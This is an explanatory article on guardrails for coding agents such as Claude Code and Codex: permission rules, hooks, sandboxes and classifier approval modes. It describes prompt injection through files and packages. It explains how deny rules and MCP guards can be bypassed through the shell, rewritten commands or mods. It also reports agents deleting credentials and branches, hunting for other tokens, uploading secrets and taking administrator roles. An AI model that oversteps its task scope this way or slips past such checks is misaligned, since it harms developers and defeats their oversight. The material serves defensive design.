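# Guardrails for autonomous coding agents: limiting scope, watching files and preventing data leaks

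## What a coding agent can touch and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by repeatedly requesting actions on a computer and reading the results. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, often for many steps without further input.

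Guardrails are controls that limit those steps. They include written rules in the agent's instructions, operating system restrictions, network traffic filters and checks on the finished code. Developers need them because an agent usually runs on their own machine, which also holds passwords and keys unrelated to the task.

### The agent loop

The model can only produce text, so a separate program, the harness, carries out actions for it. To request an action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In an example from *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the model in Codex CLI calls the shell tool, which runs typed commands, to print the project's README file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until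 the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent called Ark whose complete loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark can list, read and search files, run the test suite and propose a change. Even with these few tools, it can execute whatever code the project contains, because it can run the tests. Commercial agents add a general shell, which gives them access to nearly everything else on the machine.

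The split between model and harness matters for security because a tool call is only a request. OpenAI's *Local shell* documentation explains to developers who build their own harness that OpenAI's servers return the command and the developer's environment runs it. It recommends sandboxing or filtering commands before they reach the shell. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a running process.

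Without such a boundary, a command that the agent starts has all the developer's permissions. An operating system decides what a program may do largely by the user account it runs under, and a new process normally runs under the same account as the process that started it. The developer started the harness and the harness started the command, so the command runs under the developer's account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

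Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare this position to ring 0, the processor mode in which an operating system's core runs without restriction. They make the comparison because the user's request, the contents of a file and the output of a tool all feed one model, whose output runs with the same full authority. It is only an analogy, since the agent does not become an administrator of the laptop. Approval prompts and sandboxes limit the authority from outside, sometimes only partly. For example, the Codex sandbox that Bolin describes applies to the harness's own shell tool, while tools from external servers have to supply their own restrictions.

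### A failing test in a web shop

Suppose a developer maintains a web shop, and a test in its cart module starts to fail. The developer opens a terminal in the project directory, starts a coding agent and asks it to fix the test. In a normal run, the agent would follow the sequence Anthropic gives for this kind of request: run the test suite, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

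The laptop holds credentials as well as the cart module. The project directory contains a `.env` file, a plain text settings file that includes the shop's database password and the key for its payment provider. The developer's home directory contains SSH keys, which give access to servers and the company's code host, and credentials for the cloud account where the shop runs.

A task's scope is the set of files, commands, hosts and accounts it entitles the agent to use. The scope here is small, covering reading the project's source, editing the cart module and perhaps the test, and running the test suite, but the agent has access to the whole developer account. Nobody has written the scope down, so the agent has to infer it from one sentence.

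### Where the harm comes from

An overeager action is a harmful or unrequested step that the agent takes while trying to complete the user's task, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such incidents. Agents deleted remote branches (lines of work on a shared Git server) after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal compute cluster, and tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database.

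Some of the company's examples show how ordinary tasks can go wrong. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. An agent on the cart task could easily do the same if the test needs a database connection and the password in the test settings has expired.

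Anthropic lists honest mistakes separately, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a disposable test copy. The distinction matters little for designing controls, because in both cases the agent has wrongly inferred what the user would allow. Anthropic also lists a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time. Its defence is to block the action, whatever the cause.

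*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a measurable definition of overeager operations. An operation is overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the SSH directory. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five.

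Across 500 scenarios with the products' permission gates disabled, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before it continues. OpenHands also completed more tasks, 74.8% against Claude Code's 69.9%, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. The harness evidently matters at least as much as the choice of model.

Every scenario behind these percentages was built to contain a trap, and the automatic judge flagged some runs that a human reviewer cleared, so the percentages are not accident rates for everyday work. The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adaptively generated scenarios to provoke this behaviour and found it in 19.51% of benign tasks. In one of those tasks, a data migration, all four agent-model combinations shown in the paper leaked production credentials. Agents have also caused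 real losses. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup on the same volume.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to steer it away from the user's instructions. The attack works because a model receives everything as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from the contents of a file. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents and lists its usual sources: malicious repositories and pull requests, Git histories, the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, and responses from external tool servers. In the web shop, the injected text might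 be a comment in a library's source code that the agent opens while tracing the cart error. The developer asked for nothing unusual and may never see the comment.

Malicious code can do harm without influencing the model. Suppose the cart test fails because a package is missing, and the agent installs one that a criminal has published under a plausible name. The package's code then runs with the developer's permissions and can read the SSH keys. Checking the agent's intentions would not reveal the attack, because the agent is only trying to fix the cart.

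Extensions carry a similar risk. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026. Skills are installable packages of instructions and sometimes programs. The paper covers OpenClaw-style general-purpose assistants, not coding agents, but coding agents now load skills too, so they may face the same threat.

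### What the controls have to prevent

However an action arises, it can do three kinds of damage. One is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the environment. On the example laptop, the obvious targets are the `.env` file, the SSH keys and the cloud credentials, though the shop's source code may be worth taking too. Exfiltration can also happen without any intent to steal. Anthropic describes an agent that, to share a script for debugging, composed a command to post it to GitHub Gist, an outside service for sharing text. The company blocks this as exfiltration because the user may consider the contents confidential.

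Writes outside the task's scope include edits to local files, deletions and changes to remote systems. Some local files are more dangerous to edit than they look. NVIDIA points to `~/.zshrc`, a settings file whose contents the shell executes automatically, and to `~/.gitconfig`, where a changed address can redirect sensitive data. A change to either file affects every later session. Remote changes are harder to repair. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns that these checkpoints cannot cover databases, deployments and other remote systems.

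Repository pollution means unwanted files, secrets or out-of-scope edits that an agent has left in a codebase or its history. A debugging script left in the cart directory is a nuisance, but committing a copy of the payment key exposes it, and deleting the file in a later commit leaves the key in the history. NVIDIA notes that a poisoned configuration for hooks, the programs a harness runs automatically at fixed points, can affect everyone who clones the repository.

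### The reference monitor as a standard

Untrusted programs on shared machines were a security problem long before language models existed. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. Walls around the building did not protect against a user who already had a legitimate account and could run any program. A coding agent influenced by an attacker is in much the same position as that user.

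The study's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as read, write or execute in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- it must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can remove it
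- it must always run, with no path around it
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

The study applied these tests to a Honeywell mainframe of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the machine failed the second requirement. It also failed the third, because the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to examine in full. Successful break-ins had already shown that it failed the first.

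*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses a monitor to check each of an agent's tool calls against a policy before the tool runs. It assumes that an attacker cannot bypass the monitor, and the protection depends mostly on that assumption. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses it.

Deployed products often leave another way to do what a guardrail blocks. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks are built into individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refuses can still go through the shell. They tested whether boundaries hold and did not estimate how often an attack would succeed, but whether the boundary holds is the right thing to establish first when judging a guardrail.

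Even a perfect reference monitor only enforces a list of authorised uses, which someone has to write. The agents in Anthropic's log that deleted branches presumably had valid permission to delete them. If the developer's account may push to the shop's repository and the monitor copies the account's rights, it will allow a push that the developer didn't ask for. The list has to be narrower than the developer's rights and close to the scope of the task, which is difficult when the developer describes the task in a single sentence.

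### Five places to intervene

An agent's action passes through several layers between the developer's request and its lasting effects, and a control can act at any of them. In order, they are:

1. **Instructions.** The harness loads rules into the conversation, from its own system prompt and from project files such as `CLAUDE.md`. They do have some effect. In a paired test of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, and in 15.8% when it did not. But the model can disregard a written rule, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. By the count of Li and colleagues, rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

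2. **The tool call.** The harness has the complete request before anything happens, and can refuse it or put it to a person. If the agent working on the cart asks its file-reading tool for an SSH key, the path is there in the request. A call to run the test suite reveals much less. Once a command has started a process of its own, NVIDIA explains, the harness has no view of what that process does.

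3. **The operating system.** Restrictions here apply to every process inside the boundary, however it started. A package that tries to read the cloud credentials during the test run meets the same refusal as the agent would. The operating system works with paths, processes and accounts, however, and has no means of telling a correct edit to the cart module from a harmful one.

4. **The network.** A filter on outgoing traffic can stop stolen data at the point of departure, even after every earlier control has failed, and it can also stop the agent from reaching a production database. It is weaker when the destination is one that the task needs. The code host that stores the web shop's repository could receive the contents of `.env` just as well.

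5. **The repository.** Checks on commits, pushes and proposed changes examine what the agent leaves behind. For the cart task, a change outside the module and its test deserves a question. These checks come late, though usually before colleagues receive the code, and they cover only what enters Git. An altered `~/.zshrc` in the home directory, or a key that has already left the laptop, will not appear in the diff.

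## Permission rules and the hooks that enforce them

A permission rule allows, denies or requires approval for a class of tool calls. The harness checks each call against the rules before running it, so a denied call is blocked whatever the model was trying to do. Permission rules are these products' closest equivalent to Anderson's list of authorised uses. In a few lines, a developer can specify what the task needs and what it must not touch.

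### How the harness decides one call

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sets out the syntax for Claude Code. A rule names a tool and can add a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(npm test *)` covers shell commands that begin with `npm test`, and `Read(.env)` covers any file called `.env` in or below the current directory. When the model requests a call, Claude Code works through these steps:

1. It parses the call. One shell command can contain several, joined by operators such as `&&`, so the harness splits it into parts. It also strips certain wrappers, such as `timeout 30`, that only run another command.
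2. It looks for a deny rule. If one matches any part, the harness refuses the whole call.
3. It looks for an ask rule. A match on any part brings up a prompt for the developer.
4. It looks for allow rules. The call runs without a prompt only if every part matches one or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls`.
5. If no rule has settled the matter, the permission mode decides. In Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt for shell commands and file edits. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the call.

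For the failing cart test, a developer could write the task's scope like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Edit(/src/cart/**)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

Four calls that the agent might make then come out as follows in Manual mode:

| Requested call | Matching rules | Result |
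|---|---|---|
| `npm test -- cart` | allow, for `npm test` | runs without a prompt |
| `cat .env` | deny, for `.env` | refused |
| `git commit -m "Fix cart total" && git push origin main` | ask, for the commit; deny, for the push | refused as a whole |
| `npm install lodash` | none | prompts the developer |

`cat` is a built-in read-only command, so it would have run without a permission prompt if there were no deny rule. Claude Code applies file rules to its own file tools and to the shell commands that it recognises as reading files. The last call isn't forbidden, but the developer sees the package's name before its code runs on the laptop.

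Because of the order of the steps, a deny rule has no exceptions. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every `aws` command blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. The web shop's developer therefore can't deny all pushes and then permit pushes to one branch. The developer would need an ask rule for pushes, or a hook, instead.

Claude Code also matches deny rules more broadly than allow rules. If a command begins by setting an unfamiliar environment variable, a deny rule still applies to it but an allow rule does not. If a path is a symbolic link, a deny rule applies when either the link or its target matches, while an allow rule needs both to match. This makes sense because the developer usually just gets an unnecessary prompt when an allow rule fails to match, but the command may run when a deny rule fails to match.

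A rule still covers only the files its pattern matches, so the rule for `.env` doesn't cover a copy called `.env.old`, the file that Claude Code deleted in the tidying test described earlier. The developer would need to anticipate such copies or write a wider pattern.

### Merging user, project and organisation settings

Rules can come from several files at once. Anthropic ranks Claude Code's settings from highest to lowest priority: managed settings from the organisation, settings given on the command line, the developer's local settings for one project, the settings a team commits to the repository, and the developer's own settings for all projects. For a setting with a single value, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets it. It combines lists, so a permission list in one file adds to the lists in the others.

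Merging keeps restrictions in place, so if the shop's repository denies pushes, a developer's personal allow rule can't undo that. But merging also lets developers extend the company's allow list, even if the company meant that list to be complete. Suppose the company's managed settings allow `npm test`, deny `git push` and have no rule for `docker exec`, which runs a command inside a container. A developer can add `Bash(docker exec *)` to their own allow list, and the agent will then run any command in any container without a prompt.

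An administrator can close this gap with `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other settings file. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes similar restrictions for readable paths and network domains, but none for `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer could always add to that list.

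Codex has a stricter option for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, an administrator can list the permission profiles (named sets of access rights) that users may select. Codex then refuses every profile missing from the list, including any that future versions introduce.

Project settings arrive with the repository, so a stranger may have written them. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately but holds back its allow rules until the developer accepts a trust dialog that lists them. It also ignores a project setting that would make `bypassPermissions`, which skips prompts, the default mode. Non-interactive runs never show the trust dialog, so Anthropic advises deciding beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run, for example by loading only the user's own settings.

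### Rules in other agents

The three answers are much the same across products, but products differ in what "allow" means and how they resolve conflicts. A team that copies a policy from one agent to another can therefore get different protection.

OpenAI's *Rules* describes a format in which each rule gives the first words of a command. The ban on pushing from the web shop would look like this in Codex:

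```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Leave the push to the developer.",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

The last two fields are small tests that Codex checks when it loads the file, so a developer learns about a mistyped pattern before relying on it. The possible decisions are `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`. When several rules match, the strictest decision applies.

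In Codex, however, the agent's commands run in a sandbox by default, and `allow` lets a command run outside it without a prompt. A developer who copied the `npm test` rule from Claude Code would run the test suite, and any package code it loads, outside the operating system's confinement. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes allowing common harmless commands this way for the company's own engineers, including those for viewing and listing pull requests.

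Codex also splits compound commands less often than Claude Code. It separates a plain chain such as `git add . && git push`, but treats a script containing a redirection, a variable or a loop as a single command. This is conservative for allow rules, as OpenAI says, because a rule for `git add` will not approve the whole script. But a `forbidden` rule for `git push` will not match the script either, so the sandbox and approval settings have to handle the push. Claude Code applies deny rules to commands nested inside loops and substitutions.

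Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority. Google's *Policy engine* lists the tiers, from lowest to highest, as built-in defaults, extensions, workspace, user and administrator. A user's allow rule can therefore override an extension's deny rule, which Claude Code would not permit. The documentation also warned that workspace policies had no effect at the time, so rules that a team committed to its repository would not have protected it. In non-interactive runs, Gemini CLI denies any action that a rule would otherwise ask the user to approve.

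*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents. In the open-source OpenCode, the last matching rule applies. By default, OpenCode allows actions inside the project and prompts the user only in cases such as reading `.env` files or leaving the project directory. Pi, also open source, deliberately omits permission prompts. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi runs its tools with all the user's permissions and leaves isolation to extensions.

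The differences show up when one rule refuses `git push` and a narrower one allows `git push origin docs`:

| Agent | How it resolves the conflict | Does the push to `docs` run? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow | no |
| Codex | strictest decision | no |
| Gemini CLI | highest priority | only if the allow rule ranks higher |
| OpenCode | last match | only if the allow rule comes later |

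Ask rules need the same care, because agents differ in whether ask or allow takes precedence. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, written for an operations agent on its Azure cloud, gives allow rules precedence so that users can skip approval for a tool they have already checked. In Claude Code, ask rules take precedence, so the same two rules would still produce a prompt.

### Instruction files are only advice

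A team could also write "never push to the remote" in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, but the model can fail to follow it, as with any written rule. Anthropic states that these files don't change what Claude Code permits.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) measured how often agents break instructions of this kind. OpenCode, running GPT-5.2, attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, each with an `AGENTS.md` file. With only the file in context, 67.0% of the final patches were free of violations. Sharma then turned the instructions into executable checks that intercepted forbidden commands and reported faulty code back to the agent, and the share rose to 88.3%. When a second language model reviewed the patches against the file instead, the share was 50.3%, lower than with no review.

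The comparison favours the executable checks somewhat, because they also did the scoring. Human annotators agreed with about 83% of a sample of the violations that the checks flagged in existing code. The instructions were project conventions, such as coding style and build commands, rather than security rules, and came from files that a language model had compiled from each project's documentation. The models in use have also changed since. Even so, about a third of the patches broke at least one instruction by this measure, without an attacker trying to make the agent do so.

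Sharma's command checks also show how to enforce a written instruction. The tool puts a small program called `npm` in a directory that the shell searches before it reaches the real `npm`. When the agent types `npm`, the substitute either refuses and explains why, or passes the command on. Sharma says this protects against a well-intentioned agent's mistakes but is not a security sandbox.

Instruction files are still useful for explaining a rule. An agent that has read why pushes are banned may not waste steps trying one, but the ban itself belongs in the deny list.

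### Hooks and external policy engines

A fixed pattern can't account for circumstances. For example, the web shop's developer might want to allow edits outside the cart directory on some branches but not others, which a path pattern can't express. A hook can apply this rule because it is a program. Claude Code runs it before a tool call, and it can check the current branch before allowing or refusing the edit.

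Anthropic's PreToolUse hooks can refuse a tool call, force a permission prompt or skip the prompt that would otherwise appear. A hook's refusal overrides any allow rule, but its approval does not override deny or ask rules, so a faulty hook can't undo a ban in the settings. A developer can therefore allow all shell commands in the settings and use a hook to reject the few they have ruled out.

This precedence has one exception. Claude Code also accepts extensions called mods, and some of them decide permission checks after the hooks have run. If the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused. Anyone relying on deny rules in that situation has to trust every mod they install.

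Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex has adopted Claude Code's names for hook events almost word for word. That should make it easier to use one policy program with several agents, and some security tools now do this.

Prempti is an experimental example from Falco, an open-source project that checks running systems against security rules. As Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, explains, it runs as a background service on the developer's machine. Suppose the agent working on the cart asks to read an SSH key:

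- Prempti's hook fires before Claude Code carries out the call.
- A small program, the interceptor, sends a description of the call to Falco through a local socket. It includes the tool's name, the file path and the agent's working directory.
- Falco compares the description with its rules. The default set denies access to the SSH directory, cloud credentials and `.env` files.
- The interceptor returns the verdict, which can be allow, deny or ask. With a denial, the agent also receives the rule's explanation and can show it to the developer.

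Prempti logs each call and its verdict. According to Falco, this lets a developer reconstruct the order of events in a session, which the final state of the files wouldn't show. In monitor mode, Prempti evaluates and logs calls but doesn't block them. Grasso recommends using this mode for a few sessions and adjusting the rules before turning on enforcement. The announcement doesn't include figures for how many harmful calls the default rules catch or how many harmless ones they block, so a team would need a trial period to find out.

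One of Grasso's sample rules shows why the adjustment is necessary. It blocks any shell command containing the text `| sh`, to stop the agent from feeding downloaded text straight into a shell. But it would also block `| sha256sum`, which only computes a checksum, and it would miss a pipe to the shell with different spacing.

Prempti runs under the developer's own account, so it needs no administrator rights. But the agent's commands run under the same account, and Prempti keeps its custom rules in the developer's home directory, so without a sandbox the operating system would normally let a command edit them. The default rules detect some attempts to alter hooks and sandbox settings, but they apply only to what the agent declares in its tool calls. Prempti therefore falls short of Anderson's first requirement, that the monitor be tamper-proof, unless another control protects its files. At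 its release, it supported only Claude Code, with Codex support planned.

### Guards offered as MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting tools to a model. A separate program, the MCP server, offers a list of tools, and the harness presents them to the model alongside its own. A guard can be an MCP server that offers, for example, a file reader that won't open `.env` or a shell tool that checks each command before running it.

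Such a guard can check only the calls that reach it. If Claude Code's native `Read` and `Bash` tools remain available, the model can use them instead and bypass the guard. This can happen without any attempt to avoid the guard, since the model has two suitable tools for reading a file and may pick either. The model can be instructed to prefer the guarded tool, but it may not follow that instruction, as with any other. A guard that runs only when the model selects it doesn't meet Anderson's second requirement, that the monitor must always run.

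The remedy is to remove the native tools. In Claude Code, a deny rule containing only the tool's name, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from the model's context. The deny list has to cover every native tool that can do the same work, because an agent denied `Bash` but not `Edit` can still change files without the guard. Gemini CLI's deny rules also hide a tool from the model.

Removing tools means the guard must do everything they did, including running the test suite. A hook will be simpler for many teams because it runs on both native and MCP calls, and the model doesn't have to call it.

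The rule `Bash(git push *)` covers only a shell command. If the developer has also connected an MCP server for the company's code host, the agent may be able to change the remote repository through one of that server's tools, which the shell rule doesn't match. Claude Code requires a separate rule for that tool, in the form `mcp__server__tool`. In a settings file, these rules can specify a server or a tool but not the tool's arguments, so a developer who wants to permit changes to one repository and refuse them for another would have to use a hook or narrow the server's own access.

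### What the text of a command leaves out

Command rules match the text of a command, and the same action can be written in many ways. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule for `git push` doesn't match a command with an option before the word `push`. Rules about arguments are even weaker. An extra option, a variable or a redirect can defeat a rule meant to restrict the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses. Anthropic recommends denying such tools in the shell, sending downloads through the harness's own web tool, which checks the domain, and adding a network filter where the restriction must hold.

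Vendors have responded by handling more and more special cases. In Manual mode, Claude Code always prompts the user before running a command of over 10,000 characters, because its parser doesn't analyse anything longer. A broad allow rule for the search tool `find` doesn't approve the option that deletes the files it finds. These additions help, but each covers only a form of command that someone has already anticipated.

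The other half of the problem is that the harness can't observe what a process does after it starts, and better parsing can't solve this. Suppose the cart tests load `.env` to connect to a database, and a helper prints the connection details, including the password, when the connection fails. The agent's call matches the allow rule, so the tests run and the harness adds their output to the conversation. The deny rule for `.env` is active but doesn't apply, because the agent doesn't ask to read the file.

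Build scripts, interpreters and compiled programs leave the same gap. Anthropic notes that its file rules do not apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. In Grasso's example, an agent writes, compiles and runs a C program. Prempti monitors the commands that compile and start the program, but nothing the program does afterwards.

Some allow rules permit more than they appear to. Tools such as `npx` and `docker exec` run whatever command follows them, so a rule with a wildcard after either one permits almost any command. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule for each combination of tool and inner command. This keeps unexpected programs from starting without a prompt, though an approved program can still do more than its name suggests.

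Permission rules are therefore more dependable against an overeager agent than against an attacker. An agent that pushes because it has misread the task will most likely type an ordinary `git push`, which the rule will block. Injected instructions can specify another form of the command that the rule doesn't match, and a malicious package doesn't make tool calls, so the rules don't apply to it. For those cases, Grasso recommends monitoring in the kernel to see what a program does, while Anthropic relies on a sandbox to limit what it can do.

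## Approval by people and by classifiers

Permission rules leave many tool calls undecided, and agents usually prompt the developer to approve or reject them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a mode in which a second language model makes this decision instead. Anthropic's tests suggest that such a model catches far more dangerous commands than people do, although most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic or firms it hired.

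### What an approval prompt asks of a developer

An approval prompt shows a proposed action, such as a shell command, and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. To decide well, the developer has to work out what the command will do on this machine, whether the task needs it and how hard it would be to undo. When the agent proposes `npm install lodash` for the cart test, the developer should know whether the module uses that package and whether the name is spelled correctly. Dozens of these prompts can appear in a day, often while the developer is concentrating on something else.

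Most permission requests are harmless, and after enough of them people stop reading closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because approving is usually right. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject. Plans are outlines of proposed work that Claude can present before it edits anything. The two rates don't measure the same judgement, since a developer may reject a plan simply to get a different design. But the plan figure does suggest that people will read and refuse a proposal when it comes up rarely and describes the whole job.

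Many developers also reduce the number of approval prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. It also found that 62% had used bypass mode, which skips prompts, or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

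*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with no restrictions.

Asking people to decide in advance may not solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1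 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then tended to say yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 had a participant's approval. An ask rule in a coding agent postpones the decision in the same way, though the study did not involve developers or coding tasks.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier, in this case a language model that judges whether an action may run. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. Later versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. A tool call passes through these steps:

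1. Permission rules apply first, as in other modes. Auto mode suspends allow rules that permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python*)`, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the commands that can do the most damage. The web shop's narrow rule for `npm test` stays in force.
2. Read-only actions and edits to ordinary project files run without review. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits through version control.
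3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of a task.
4. In its first stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass here.
5. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This removes most of the false alarms.
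6. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, in most sessions the name of the rule that applied. At launch, the agent also received an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
7. When an action has run, a separate probe scans the result for text that looks like prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's context before the agent reads the result.

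The classifier receives a reduced transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from read-only lookups) and the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because injected text would arrive there. If a file contains an instruction to send `.env` to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier sees the attempted upload but not the file's instruction, and the attempt alone is enough reason to refuse.

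Without the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier lacks some useful context. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it. Anthropic tried including the messages and results, but performance on its overeagerness test fell. Supplying only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic has since added back a few facts that the harness gathers itself. For instance, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there is any.

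Anthropic distinguishes hard denials, which no user request can override, from soft denials, which a specific request can override. Sending data to an untrusted destination is a hard denial by default, so a developer who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Force-pushing, which overwrites a remote branch's history, is a soft denial. The user has to name the branch to authorise it, so neither "clean up the repo" nor "you can force-push" is enough.

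A user can also tighten the limits by writing "don't push" in the conversation. The classifier treats this as a reason to block, but the instruction can be lost in a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule where the ban must hold. The web shop's developer would need such a rule because auto mode now permits ordinary pushes to the project's own repository, including its main branch. The launch version listed pushing directly to main as an action to block.

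After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. If a non-interactive run has nobody to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. In sessions where Anthropic's server reviews actions, Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict, an approach known as failing closed.

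Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented among its own staff. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. All three fit the pattern of overeager actions, and in each case Claude then found a safer way or checked with the user. The company picked these examples to illustrate the mechanism, so they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

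### Codex's Auto-review

Auto-review handles requests to go beyond the limits of the Codex sandbox, which by default restricts where commands can write and blocks network access. It covers requests to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked host, edit files outside the permitted locations or use an external tool that needs approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that it changes who reviews these requests but does not change the sandbox. Actions the sandbox already permits run without review.

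The reviewer is a second Codex agent that receives more context than Anthropic's classifier. The extra context should help it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to injected text and to the first agent's account of its own actions.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | most actions other than reads and project edits | requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
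| Tool results | removed | included |
| Agent's visible messages | removed | included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | removed | removed |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens then | the developer gets prompts again | Codex interrupts the turn |

A developer who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

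Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. In 4 of the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, so 3 actions led to a question for the user.

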